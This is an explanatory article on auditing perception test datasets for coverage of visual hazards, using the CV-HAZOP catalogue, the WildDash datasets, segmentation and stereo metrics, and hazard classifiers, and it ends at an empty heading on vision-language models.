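# Auditing perception test datasets for coverage of visual hazards

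## What a hazard coverage audit is and what it starts from

A hazard coverage audit is a check on the images that developers use to test a camera-based system. The auditor takes a published list of conditions that can make such systems fail, looks for each one in the test images, and counts how many of the conditions appear. A driving system may score 90% on several thousand images, but if none of them contains low sun, the score is little evidence of how well the system will work when a driver turns into low sun. The same is true if the images don't include a wet windscreen or a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van.

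A visual hazard is a condition in the scene, the light, the air or the camera that can lower the output quality of a vision algorithm. It need not look dangerous. For example, a blank white wall is a visual hazard for a system that measures distance by comparing two camera views, because the wall has no features to match between the two views.

Some visual hazards turn up in crash reports. Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) reported that the US had opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system after four crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later counted nine incidents and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA describes the problem as a failure to detect that poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver. In its *Information Request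 ID EA26002-01*, the agency asks Tesla about its testing activities as well as its design. An audit of Tesla's test images would show what they contained, which can't be inferred from the crashes alone.

### Why a larger test set is not enough

Testers cannot cover every possible input by collecting more images. A small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, and at 8 bits each pixel takes one of 256 values, so there are 256^307,200 different images, or about 10^739,811. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues used this figure to make this point in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). Many of those images are noise that no camera would record, but the rest are still far too many to test.

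Testers therefore need equivalence classes, which are groups of images that pose the same difficulty, so that one image can represent its group. Defining these classes is routine for most software but hard for images, because nobody can specify mathematically the set of all images that show a tree. A hazard list describes the classes in words instead. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, in a short article for the magazine ERCIM News, give "all images that contain a glare" as one such class. They say they want to choose the right 100 km of driving instead of covering a million km.

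That is an ambitious target, and it depends on the algorithm responding similarly to all members of a class. Glare ranges from a faint streak to an almost entirely white frame, and a system that handles the streak may fail on the white frame. A single glare image shows that the testers considered glare, but it is weak evidence that the system can handle it.

Adding images at random can even make failures in rare situations harder to see, because common situations then dominate the average. Suppose a system scores 0.80 on each of 990 ordinary images and 0.20 on each of ten images with glare. Its mean score is 0.794, which looks good. Adding 9,000 more ordinary images raises the mean to 0.799, although the system still does just as badly in glare.

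Most well-known vision datasets serve as benchmarks. Research groups run their algorithms on the same fixed images, and the scores are used to rank the algorithms. Validation tests whether a particular system can do its task reliably, including under difficult conditions. (Verification, the other half of software quality assurance, checks that a program matches its specification and has no bugs.) A benchmark can rank algorithms using easy images as long as the scores differ, but validation needs images likely to expose a weakness, and Zendel and colleagues conclude that benchmark sets are not suited to it.

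Zendel (2023) adds in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* that researchers use their position on a public leaderboard to show that a method is good, so they gain from solving the benchmark dataset even when this does nothing for the underlying task. A dataset built for ranking methods would still be a reasonable starting point for validation if it happened to contain every relevant hazard, and an audit can show whether it does.

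### HAZOP and the CV-HAZOP catalogue

A hazard list that a few engineers write from memory will contain mostly failures they have already seen. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a method for searching more widely. It originated in the process industries, and IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the international standard for it. A team of specialists divides a system into parts and describes what the designer intends each part to do, in terms of properties such as temperature or pressure. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to every property. The seven basic ones are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For example, "more" applied to pressure means pressure above the intended level, and the team works out its possible causes and consequences. The team leaves combinations that make no sense blank. The procedure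 is systematic, but the results still depend on the team's experience and judgement.

Zendel and colleagues applied this method to computer vision. They wanted a list that would cover many kinds of vision system, so they modelled a generic one as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or water, meets objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm to interpret. Anything that causes a loss of information along the way counts as a hazard, and the analysts file it under the place where it first occurs. This definition is weaker than the IEC standard's, where a hazard is a source of potential harm to people, property or the environment, because a loss of information may not lead to harm.

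The model has seven locations: light sources, medium, object, objects (for effects that arise between several of them), the optics and mechanics of the camera, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, 52 in all. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The analysts added five guide words for space, such as "close" or "in front of", and five for time, such as "faster" or "early", to the seven basic ones. That makes 17 guide words and 52 × 17 = 884 combinations of parameter and guide word. Some combinations yielded nothing, and others yielded several distinct meanings. After a year of work, the 2015 version of the catalogue, CV-HAZOP, had 947 entries.

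The catalogue has grown since then. Zendel gives 1,470 entries for the online list, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the auditor records which version of the catalogue was used. Each entry has its own number, called a hazard ID (HID). The IDs roughly follow the path of the light. For example, HID 16 concerns a light source, HID 271 the medium and HID 1350 the algorithm.

Here is HID 183 in full, in a version that Zendel and colleagues reworded in 2017 for systems with two cameras:

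| Field | Content for HID 183 |
|---|---|
| Location | Medium |
| Parameter | Transparency |
| Guide word | Less |
| Meaning | The medium is optically thicker than expected |
| Consequence | Less light passes through |
| Hazard | Contrast is lower than expected, which could cause mismatches |
| What to look for | Fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance from the camera |

The last row matters most to an auditor because it describes something a person can find in a picture. A road scene fits the entry if the nearest car is sharp and the farthest has faded into grey, but not if distant cars are still crisp under a uniformly grey sky. The rows above explain why fog is a problem and help the auditor judge doubtful images.

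Applying a different guide word, "as well as", to transparency gives a very different hazard, HID 189, in which the scene contains two media of different optical thickness. Light bends where they meet, so an object appears to be in the wrong place, as stones do under clear water. Fog and refraction look little alike, and an engineer who thought of one might easily miss the other.

Conversely, different hazards can look the same in an image, which makes an auditor's work harder. Zendel links eight IDs to overexposure, spread across light sources, objects and the camera, and all of them may produce the same white patch. An analyst needs to know the cause to prevent the fault, but someone with only the finished image often cannot tell whether a lamp was too bright or the exposure was too long.

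### The vision tasks and their scores

Whether a condition is a hazard depends on what the system is trying to do. Four tasks account for most of the audits.

**Stereo matching** estimates distance from two cameras side by side. For each pixel in one image, the algorithm looks for the pixel in the other that shows the same point in the scene. The horizontal offset between the two pixels is the disparity, which is larger for near objects than for far ones. For cameras with parallel axes, the distance is f × B / d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the disparity in pixels. With f = 700 and B = 0.5 m, a disparity of 35 pixels means 10 m and a disparity of 7 pixels means 50 m. If the algorithm computes 5 pixels instead of 7, the estimated distance is 70 m instead of 50 m. The same two-pixel error on the nearer object changes the estimate by only about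 60 cm.

**Semantic segmentation** assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person, so a row of parked cars becomes one region labeled "car".

**Instance segmentation** finds and outlines each countable object separately, so the same row becomes five cars, each with its own outline. It leaves out areas such as road and sky.

**Panoptic segmentation** combines the two: every pixel gets a class, and pixels of countable objects also get the identity of the individual object.

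To score any of these, testers need ground truth, the reference answer for an image. In segmentation this is usually a hand-drawn map of labels. In stereo matching it is a map of correct disparities, often from a laser scanner. Hazards can damage the ground truth as well as the algorithm's output. Zendel and colleagues found this in KITTI, a widely used dataset of road scenes, where reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials also disturbed the laser scanner. Ground truth was available for 45.7% of pixels overall but for only 37.4% of those inside the areas the experts outlined as hazards. An image that contains a hazard may therefore be of little use for testing, because the hazardous area has no ground truth.

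The usual score for semantic segmentation is based on intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union. Suppose a car covers 100 pixels in the ground truth, and the algorithm marks 90 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly. The union is 100 + 90 − 80 = 110 pixels, so the IoU is 80/110, or about 0.73. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average over classes. If the road scores 0.95, the car class 0.73 and pedestrians 0.40, the mIoU is about 0.69. Pedestrians count as much as road in this average, even though they occupy far fewer pixels. Hazards get no such equal weighting. Benchmarks normally pool the pixels of a class over all images before computing its IoU, so a few foggy images have little effect on the score.

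Panoptic quality (PQ) also has to take account of objects that the system misses or invents. A predicted segment matches a true one if they have the same class and their IoU is above 0.5. For each class,

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of all matches) / (matches + ½ × false segments + ½ × missed segments),

and the overall PQ is again the average over classes. Take an image with three cars. The system finds two of them, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7, misses the third, and reports a fourth that does not exist. Its PQ for cars is 1.5 / (2 + ½ + ½) = 0.5. The two cars it found are outlined fairly well, at 0.75 on average, and the errors in counting account for the rest of the loss.

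### The steps of an audit

With a catalogue, a task and a dataset in hand, the work runs in this order:

1. State the task and the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the system has to work.
2. Filter the catalogue down to a checklist for that task and domain, and reword entries that are too general to recognise in an image.
3. Go through the dataset and mark which hazards on the checklist each image contains.
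4. Calculate the hazard coverage, which is the share of checklist entries for which the dataset holds at least one usable image. If 70 out of 100 entries have one, coverage is 70%.
5. Read the gaps. Zendel and colleagues treat each entry without an image as an informal specification for a new test case, so HID 183 without a match becomes a request for a foggy scene with objects at several distances.
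6. Find or record the missing images, prepare their ground truth, and build them into the benchmark.
7. Run the system and compare its performance on images with and without each hazard.
8. Add images outside the system's specification, for which the right response is to mark the output as invalid.

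## Narrowing the catalogue to a checklist for one task

The CV-HAZOP catalogue covers vision systems in general, so most of its entries are irrelevant to any particular one. A system that works from a single pair of images does not need an entry about a lamp that flickers between frames, and a system that runs only inside a warehouse does not need entries about snow. The auditor has to remove such entries and reword the rest so that a person can check them against an image. Every later figure in the audit depends on the resulting checklist, because the audit cannot report a removed hazard as missing from the dataset.

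### Intent and domain

Zendel and colleagues begin by briefly stating the algorithm's intent, or what it should achieve, and its domain, which corresponds to the ODD. In their 2015 example, stereo matching, the intent was to compute a dense disparity map from two cameras in a fixed arrangement. The domain was indoor rooms and outdoor road scenes, including snow, fog and rain.

They also shortened the list by assuming that the algorithm would use only greyscale images, that the two cameras would start and stop each exposure at the same instants, and that nothing from earlier images would be available. Without colour, for example, swapped colour channels cannot matter, and without earlier images many hazards that unfold over time no longer apply. These simplifications saved work in a proof of concept, and Zendel and colleagues say that a specific stereo evaluation should reconsider them. The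 checklist for a car whose two cameras can drift a few milliseconds apart would need to include the entries on timing.

Once both statements are written down, the auditor checks each catalogue entry to see whether the situation it describes can arise in this task and whether it would do any harm there. For the entries that pass, the auditor then checks whether a person can see the hazard in a finished image and whether two people who read the entry would look for the same thing. Zendel calls this process "concretization" and assigns it to experts and users of the application together.

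### The 2015 filtering and the entries nobody could judge

Six computer vision experts, some of them new to the catalogue, sorted its 947 entries for the stereo task. They judged 552 entries (58%) not applicable and 289 (31%) relevant. They could not decide the other 106 (11%) from the existing test images, because the answer required background knowledge.

HID 1162, from a later stereo list, illustrates the problem. It concerns a camera whose pixels are clearly rectangular, for example twice as long in one direction as in the other. Before stereo matching, software normally rectifies the images, warping them so that matching points lie in the same row. It can correct the proportions in the same step. Anyone looking at the rectified image may then need the camera's data sheet to find out what shape the original pixels had.

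It seems better to keep such entries on a separate list than to mark them as missing or delete them. Marking them as missing could report a gap that does not exist, and deleting them could leave a real hazard untested without anyone knowing. The list should note who or what could settle each entry. For example, the recording team may know the exposure settings, and the calibration files may show whether a camera has shifted.

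### Why the 2017 list has only 117 entries

The six experts found about 80% of the relevant entries specific enough as they stood and reworded only the other 20%. But two years later, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues wrote that different analysts might interpret the same generic entry considerably differently when applying it to a real task.

HID 376 has the generic meaning "Object is less complex than expected". One analyst might reasonably choose a picture of a white wall, another a plain cardboard box, and a third a distant car that is only a few pixels wide. If they are working on different datasets, a difference between their results may come from how they interpreted the entry and not from the images.

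The revised method therefore has three rules. The analysts decide whether each entry is relevant to the task. They agree on one summary of it, which states as precisely as possible what a test image must contain. They merge duplicates to keep the list short.

Zendel and colleagues then filtered the catalogue again for almost the same task as in 2015: computing disparity maps from two images, without earlier or later frames, for indoor scenes and outdoor driving. They left out most of the temporal hazards and started with about 750 generic entries. They removed the many entries that were plainly outside the scope of stereo vision and discussed the remaining 350 one at a time. The final list had 117 entries, as some were too extreme for the domain and many others became duplicates of entries already on the list.

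Duplicates are to be expected once the wording describes what is visible, as the eight IDs for overexposure suggest. Most temporal hazards were removed, but some involving motion remained because a single exposure can record motion as blur. HID 904, for instance, requires an image with parts clearly blurred by motion.

Two filterings for nearly the same task produced lists of 289 and 117 entries, so a coverage percentage based on one list can't be compared with one based on the other. Neither length is the correct one. The shorter list is easier to apply consistently, but some of the difference comes from judgements about what counts as extreme, which another team might have made differently.

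Zendel and colleagues also found that the analysts had to revise the list after first using it, because trying to match entries to real images exposed misunderstandings, annotation biases and further redundancies. Revising the list is sensible, but analysts who know which images they have may be tempted to reword an entry until one of them fits. Recording the date and reason for each change would let others check for this. The auditor also has to recheck any images marked under the old wording.

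### From generic wording to something a person can find

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Supplemental Material*, to the same paper, print the generic and the specialised versions side by side. Here are six of the entries, slightly shortened:

| HID | Generic meaning | What to look for in a stereo pair |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mirrors fake additional light sources | A light source and its mirror image, both visible and on the same epipolar line |
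| 63 | The light source moves faster than expected | A visible light source with a long, thin shape, such as a neon tube, that creates a stretched overexposed area |
| 376 | The object is less complex than expected | A simple object that is not flat and has no texture or shading of its own, such as a grey sphere |
| 481 | The object has both shiny and dull surfaces | A large glare spot that hides different areas in the left and right images |
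| 482 | The object has both shiny and dull surfaces | A large glare spot that hides the same areas in both images |
| 926 | The transparency of the lenses varies irregularly | Similar amounts of dirt on both lenses, but in different places |

The new wording of HID 376 settles the argument about the white wall, which does not qualify because it is flat. Another entry, HID 444, covers images with large areas that have no texture.

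HID 6 shows how much the task can add to an entry. An epipolar line is the line in one image on which the match for a given point in the other image must lie. After rectification it is a row of pixels, and the algorithm searches only along that row. A mirror can therefore mislead the algorithm most easily when the lamp and its reflection are in the same row. Zendel and colleagues give the example of a candle with a large mirror directly behind it. If the reflection is well above the candle, the algorithm never compares the two, so the picture would not test this hazard even though it contains a mirror and a false light source. A segmentation system does not search along rows in this way, so its checklist would need different wording.

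The two glare entries, HID 481 and HID 482, share a generic meaning but pose different problems. When a glare spot hides the same part of an object from both cameras, neither image has detail there to match. When the light source is close to the object and the cameras, the spot can fall on different parts of the object in the two views. Each camera then sees some detail that the other has lost, and the algorithm may match the two glare spots and compute a distance for a point that isn't there. An auditor working from the generic entry could tick it after finding either case and not notice that the other was missing.

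Rewording can also change the hazard. The generic version of HID 63 describes a light source that moves too fast, so there is too little light. The specialised version requires a long, thin light source that causes overexposure. A moving lamp and a neon tube can both appear as a bright streak in a single image, which may explain the choice, but a picture of a neon tube doesn't test how the system handles weak light from a moving lamp. If moving lamps matter for the application, the checklist needs a separate entry for them.

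Careful wording did not remove all doubt about whether an image matched a hazard. The supplement lists 76 accepted matches and 65 disputed ones. The group set some of the 65 aside because the ground truth was missing or the affected area was too small, not because of a disagreement about meaning. But HID 481, one of the more precisely worded hazards on the list, has an accepted image in one dataset and disputed images in three others.

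### WildDash and its ten clusters

The next filtering served a different purpose. In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues used the catalogue to build a new set of road images for semantic and instance segmentation, so they needed hazards they could find pictures of.

Their task definition is more detailed than the one for stereo. The algorithm works from one colour image and uses a fixed set of labels they adapted from Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes. All images show the view ahead from a vehicle, from roughly the angle of a driver or front passenger. The camera may be outside the vehicle or behind the windscreen.

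Label definitions are also part of the intent, and they affect which hazards matter. WildDash includes traffic from around the world, so its rules normally class a three-wheeled motorised rickshaw as a motorcycle. The system therefore has to put a vehicle with a roof and a passenger cabin in the same class as an ordinary motorbike. This difficulty would not arise if rickshaws had their own class.

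As in 2017, Zendel and colleagues removed most temporal hazards, because the algorithm had to work from one image. They reviewed the remaining entries and reworded those that fitted the task. They then merged them into ten clusters:

| Cluster | Examples |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus, compression artifacts |
| Road coverage | Materials covering the road, changes in its appearance |
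| Distortion | Lens distortion, for example from a wide-angle lens |
| Hood | The vehicle's own engine cover is visible |
| Occlusion | Another object or the edge of the image hides part of an object |
| Overexposure | Overexposed areas, glare, halos |
| Particles | Mist, fog, rain or snow that reduces visibility |
| Underexposure | Dark areas, twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual members of a class |
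| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections of the car's interior |

(WildDash calls the second cluster just "coverage". It refers to the road surface and has nothing to do with hazard coverage.)

Zendel and colleagues say they would ideally have evaluated each hazard separately, but one obstacle was that real recordings did not supply enough test cases to reach a conclusion about every hazard. The WildDash benchmark had 141 images within the system's specification, which would be about 1.2 images per entry if they were divided among as many entries as the stereo list has. An image can show several hazards at once, which helps a little, but not enough to measure how a system performs on each.

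The other obstacle was that, as with overexposure, the person marking an image often cannot tell what caused the effect it shows. A car may be blurred because it was moving or because the camera was out of focus. With clusters, the person does not have to guess the cause.

### Fine entries or clusters

Whether to use fine or broad entries depends on what the auditor wants to do with the result. Fine entries are better for finding gaps, since each missing entry describes the image to record. For HID 926, that is a stereo pair with different patterns of dirt on the two lenses. A report that the dataset is short of "windscreen" images gives much less guidance, since smudges, raindrops and reflections are different things to photograph.

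Clusters are better than fine entries for measuring performance. Zendel and colleagues noted in the 2017 paper that one test case per hazard gives useful insights but is not enough for representative statistics. A team that wants 30 images per checklist item, with one hazard per image, needs 3,510 images with ground truth if it lists 117 fine entries, but only 300 if it groups them into ten clusters.

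The saving has a price, because a gap inside a cluster is invisible. The 2017 stereo list has six separate entries for things that would probably all count as "particles" in WildDash:

- fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance (HID 183)
- hailstones, snowflakes or raindrops that look like parts of the scene (HID 244)
- a cloud of pollen or small leaves (HID 245)
- a scene with particles in one half and none in the other, for example because a roof keeps off the rain (HID 259)
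- a single particle so close to the camera that it resembles an object (HID 266)
- particles blurred by their own movement (HID 271)

If a dataset's only images of particles are a few pictures of light snow, the particles cluster would count as covered, but five entries in the fine list could still have no image.

This problem arose in WildDash. One of its test models, a segmentation network trained on another set of street images, reached an mIoU of 30.2% on images without particles and 29.3% on those that annotators had graded as severely affected. The effect of fog and heavy rain may be larger than this gap suggests, because Zendel and colleagues reported that the particles cluster also included slight snowfall and that performance within it varied widely. They planned to split the cluster in two.

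The split had not happened by 2022. The WildDash 2 paper, which Zendel reprints in his dissertation, covers a larger successor dataset but still has ten clusters and groups fog, rain and snow together. The small number of affected images may be part of the reason. Only 1.9% of the dataset's 5,032 images, or about 96, have a high grade for particles, and these cover all three kinds of weather. For distortion the share is 0.1%, or about five images, so clustering does not guarantee a large enough sample either.

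Rain is especially hard to trace through these clusters. Many still images of rain show no drops in the air, and others show water mainly on the windscreen, which go under "windscreen". A team checking whether it has tested its system in rain would have to look in at least two clusters, neither of which separates rain from other things.

An auditor can avoid some of this by recording the hazard ID as well as the cluster whenever the image makes the cause clear, as with fog. In many blurred images the cause is unclear, and the cluster alone is enough. The team can then measure performance by cluster and still search for gaps by hazard. This takes more work per image, but far less than going through the whole dataset again when someone asks about a particular hazard, such as rain.

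### How a gap can disappear on paper

The team uses the domain statement to remove entries before anyone has looked at an image, so gaps in coverage are easiest to overlook at this step. Suppose a checklist has 100 entries, 70 of which have images, and 15 of the 30 missing ones concern rain, snow and fog. If the team restricts the domain to dry, clear weather, those 15 entries leave the list and coverage rises from 70% to 82% without any new images.

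Leaving out hazards that fall outside the system's stated domain may be reasonable. Testing for snow would be wasted effort for a robot that never leaves a factory. The restriction is justified if something actually keeps the system within its domain, such as a locked gate or a reliable check that switches it off in fog. A car is a harder case, because fog can form while it is already on the road, even if its stated domain excludes fog.

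A team auditing its own product should write the domain statement from the product's intended use and finalize it before opening the dataset, because a domain based on the available images will tend to leave out whatever those images lack. Zendel and colleagues did choose the domain for their 2017 stereo audit with the test datasets in mind, but this made sense for comparing existing datasets. They also kept the domain broad, with indoor scenes, streets and difficult weather.

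A team can also keep conditions outside the domain on the checklist instead of deleting them. Zendel and colleagues point out that not every system has to work in rain or snow, or with a very wide field of view, and that the domain can determine whether such an image is a border case or a negative test case. In a border case the system should still produce a meaningful result, while in a negative test case it should mark its output as invalid. Both behaviours can be tested, so a team that excludes rain from its domain can keep the rain entries on the list as negative test cases.

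It helps to record why the team deleted each entry. The 2015 total of 552 "not applicable" entries combines hazards that stereo matching rules out with hazards outside the chosen domain. The difference matters when the product changes. If the manufacturer of an indoor robot decides to sell it for outdoor use, the team can still leave out the entries that make no sense for the algorithm, but it has to restore every entry it deleted because the robot worked indoors.

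## Marking which hazards each image contains, by hand and automatically

Once the checklist is ready, the auditor marks which of its hazards each image contains. This is the most laborious part of an audit, since checking 1,000 images against 117 entries can take up to 117,000 judgements.

An auditor can go through the checklist and look for one good image per entry, as in the stereo audits, or go through the images and grade each one for every hazard cluster, as in WildDash. The first method is enough to find gaps. The second takes longer, but a team needs it to compare a system's performance with and without a hazard. Software can help with both, but it makes mistakes that affect the coverage figure.

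### Searching for one image per entry

In the method Zendel and colleagues used for their 2017 stereo audit, the analyst first looks through the whole dataset and notes what recurs and what looks difficult, such as visible lamps, large glare spots, mirror-like reflections, transparent objects and very dark areas. This speeds up the search through the checklist, because the analyst already knows roughly where to look.

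A candidate image matches an entry only if it meets every restriction in the entry's wording. HID 926, for instance, requires dirt on both lenses in different places, so an image with dirt on only one lens does not match.

The affected area should also be large enough to affect the test result. Zendel and colleagues suggest about 1/64 of the image, which is 80 by 60 pixels in a 640 by 480 image. Even if an algorithm gets every pixel in such an area wrong, the error rate for the whole image rises by only 1.6 percentage points, and smaller areas have less effect. This rule of thumb suits large surfaces better than people. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a pedestrian 1.8 m tall and 0.5 m wide who stands 10 m away covers about 126 by 35 pixels, slightly less than 1/64 of that image, so glare that hides exactly this pedestrian would fail the size test. A team that cares about pedestrians should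 therefore allow smaller areas and mark their location, so that it can score them separately. A box around the area is quicker to draw than an exact outline.

If several images match an entry, the analyst prefers one that shows no other hazard, because when a system fails on an image with both fog and motion blur, nobody can tell which caused the failure. If every candidate shows several hazards, the analyst takes the one in which the relevant hazard is strongest and covers the largest area. This makes the test hard, so a system that fails it may still cope with a milder case. Zendel and colleagues would have liked series of images of increasing difficulty, which would show when an algorithm starts to fail.

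Viewing order also matters. In the 2015 audit, the annotation software showed the images in random order. Many driving datasets consist of sequences in which neighbouring images look almost the same. An analyst who always starts at the beginning will take most examples from the first few streets and will be tired by the last ones.

At least two people should analyse each dataset, because one person's reading of an entry may be unusual. In 2017, two analysts joined the five authors to make this possible. The percentage of images on which two people agree is a poor measure of how well they agree about a hazard. Suppose each of them marks five out of 1,000 images as showing refraction, and they choose different images. They agree on 990 images, or 99%, but on no examples of refraction.

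For 19 of the 117 entries, Zendel and colleagues found only matches that they set aside as doubtful. These entries belong on a separate list, like those that nobody could judge from the images, because counting them as covered would overstate what the dataset can test.

One shortcut is to run several algorithms on the dataset and inspect only the images with the worst scores. This can find hazards quickly, but Zendel and colleagues warn that the result depends on the chosen performance measure and carries over any repetition in the dataset. It would also miss a hazard that those algorithms handle well but another system does not.

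Even with one image per entry, the method can be too slow for large datasets. Zendel and colleagues left out two recent datasets, each with more than 100,000 images, because they could not have processed them in time.

### Grading every image

For WildDash, Zendel and colleagues assigned about 1,800 candidate images a severity level of "none", "low" or "high" for each of the ten hazard clusters. The level is "high" if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or affects the appearance of people or vehicles. Every other occurrence is "low".

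Under the second condition, a small effect can count as severe depending on where it appears in the image. A few raindrops on the windscreen are "low" in front of the sky but "high" in front of a cyclist. This avoids the difficulty with the 1/64 rule, since what happens to people and vehicles matters most in driving.

The rule still leaves room for judgement, because it doesn't define "large parts" or specify how much a person's appearance has to change. With a third grade, a team also needs more images. In *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, a 2018 presentation on WildDash, Murschitz gave the aim as more than 15 images for each hazard and severity level. Each image counts towards ten clusters at once, so this doesn't require 15 × 10 × 3 = 450 different images, but someone has to search for the rare combinations.

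A grade for the whole image does not record where the hazard is. If glare covers only the upper left corner, the rest of the image will dominate the score, and the glare may appear harmless. For this reason, Zendel and colleagues recommended in 2017 that analysts also label areas within the image.

### Hazards that remove the ground truth

In datasets such as KITTI, where the reference answers come from a laser scanner, the areas an auditor most wants to score may lack one, because many surfaces that are difficult for a stereo camera are also difficult for the scanner. The scanner measures distance by timing how long pulses of light take to return. A very dark surface may absorb so much of a pulse that the scanner detects nothing. A mirror-like surface reflects the pulse away, so the scanner either gets no return or measures the distance to another object. Glass lets much of the light through,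 so the scanner may measure the distance to an object behind it. Occlusion also causes gaps, because the scanner and the cameras view the scene from different positions.

The pixels without ground truth are therefore likely to be the hardest ones. Suppose an analyst outlines 1,000 pixels around a shiny car door. The scanner provides ground truth for 374 of them, all on the duller parts near the edge, and the algorithm gets 34 of these wrong. It also gets all 626 pixels on the shiny part wrong, but these have no ground truth to score them against. The measured error is 34/374, or 9%, while the real error is 660/1,000, or 66%.

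An auditor should record how much of each marked area has ground truth and inspect where the gaps are. If the hazard falls in a gap, the image does not count towards hazard coverage. The checklist entry should read "present but cannot be scored", because the team needs better ground truth, not another picture of the same kind. Computer-generated scenes are one way to get it, because the rendering software computes the distance to every visible point. In segmentation, annotators can usually mark a shiny door easily, but dense fog is harder because they may not be able to see the objects through it.

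*ObsDriveBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark for driving in bad weather, records this kind of loss by labeling how observable each object is to the camera, the laser scanner and the radar. An auditor could use these labels to find objects that the camera barely shows but another sensor measured well, which are the most useful ones for testing a camera-based system.

### The WildDash 2 classifiers

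Grading thousands of images by hand is slow, and most raw video shows nothing unusual. In *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues therefore trained ten prototype classifiers, one for each hazard cluster, to predict the severity level a person would assign.

Each classifier is a ResNet50, a widely used image recognition network, already trained on other images. Zendel and colleagues trained it further on a random 80% of the WildDash 2 images and tested it on the other 20%. Because severe cases are rare, they trained with focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly.

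They report accuracy and macro F1. Accuracy is the share of images that get the right grade. For each grade, precision is the share of the classifier's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it flags. The F1 score for that grade is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the mean of the three F1 scores, so each grade counts equally, however rare it is.

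The last three columns below come from the counts that Zendel and colleagues published for the test images, about 1,060 for most hazards:

| Hazard cluster | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Graded "high" by people | Flagged "high" by classifier | Correct "high" flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 53.0% | 44.2% | 63 | 148 | 21 |
| Road coverage | 79.5% | 61.2% | 108 | 113 | 57 |
| Distortion | 73.5% | 39.1% | 0 | 35 | 0 |
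| Hood | 93.1% | 90.4% | 206 | 201 | 187 |
| Occlusion | 57.2% | 57.2% | 468 | 414 | 281 |
| Overexposure | 91.4% | 69.2% | 90 | 56 | 41 |
| Particles | 80.0% | 48.0% | 23 | 65 | 11 |
| Underexposure | 78.5% | 57.7% | 68 | 108 | 46 |
| Variations | 94.4% | 39.1% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Windscreen | 75.1% | 65.5% | 49 | 69 | 27 |

The classifier for variations, meaning unusual vehicles or people, has the highest accuracy of all, 94.4%, but is useless for finding severe cases. People had graded four of its 1,061 test images "high", 60 "low" and 997 "none". The classifier found none of the four "high" images and only seven of the 60 "low" ones. A program that always answered "none" would be 94.0% accurate, so the classifier's accuracy means very little. Its F1 scores are 0.97 for "none", 0.20 for "low" and 0 for "high", so its macro F1, the mean of the three, is only 0.39.

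Zendel and colleagues attribute the weak results for distortion, particles and variations to the small number of severe cases. The hood classifier did best. It had many examples to learn from, and the car's hood always appears at the bottom of the image.

Zendel and colleagues estimate that the classifiers reduce the effort of finding interesting images about tenfold for six of the hazards (road coverage, hood, occlusion, overexposure, windscreen and underexposure). The figures for overexposure make this plausible. Without the classifier, a person has to look at about 12 test images to find one with high overexposure. Nearly three in four of the images it flags have high overexposure, so the effort per image found drops almost ninefold. The reduction must be much smaller for occlusion on these test images, because 44% of them have high occlusion. The tenfold figure presumably applies to raw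 video, where such images are rarer.

The saving means missing 49 of the 90 images with high overexposure, because they are not flagged "high". Someone collecting new images can accept this, because there is always more video to search. The missing images matter more to an auditor who wants to know what a fixed dataset contains.

A person can find most of the severe cases by reviewing every image the classifier grades "low" or "high". For underexposure, they would view 313 of 1,059 images and see 67 of the 68 severe cases. For particles, they would view 247 of 1,061 images and see 22 of the 23 severe cases. This works less well for overexposure, because the classifier graded 27 of the 90 severe cases "none".

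### Correcting a count for errors

A team that simply counts the flags will get the coverage wrong and may overestimate or underestimate it. On these test images, it would find no images with high variations, although there are four, and 35 with high distortion, although there are none. It would count nearly three times too many images with high particles, and 56 overexposed images instead of 90. If the team needed 80 overexposed images, it would look for 24 more even though it already had enough.

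When the error rates are known, a team can correct the count. Let N be the number of images and T the unknown number that really show the hazard. The classifier flags a share r of those T images (its recall) and, by mistake, a share f of the other N − T. The total number of flags is therefore

flags = r × T + f × (N − T),

and solving for T gives

T = (flags − f × N) / (r − f).

For high overexposure, r is 41/90, or 45.6%. The classifier also flagged 15 of the 971 other images, so f is about 1.54%. With 56 flags in total, T = (56 − 16.4) / 0.440 = 90. This must match the 90 images used to calculate r, because both error rates come from the same images as the flags.

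Suppose the classifier flags 300 of the 10,000 images in a new dataset. The formula then gives T = (300 − 154) / 0.440, or about 330. The raw count of 300 is close to this estimate only because two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel. About 150 of the flags are wrong, and about 180 overexposed images have no flag.

This estimate is uncertain, because 15 mistakes in 971 images means the true value of f could reasonably be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.5%. Raising f across that range alone lowers the estimate from about 470 to about 120. When a hazard is rare, most images don't show it, so even a small change in the rate of false flags has a large effect.

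The error rates may also differ on the new dataset. WildDash 2 consists of selected, difficult scenes from dashcams around the world, and Zendel and colleagues say that it is too small to train classifiers that are reliable on arbitrary driving images. If the classifier flagged only 100 of the 10,000 images, the formula would give a negative number, which would show that f is too high for this dataset. A less extreme mismatch would not be obvious from the result. Even a correct estimate gives only the number of images and does not identify them, but the audit needs at least one actual image for each entry.

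### Vision-language models

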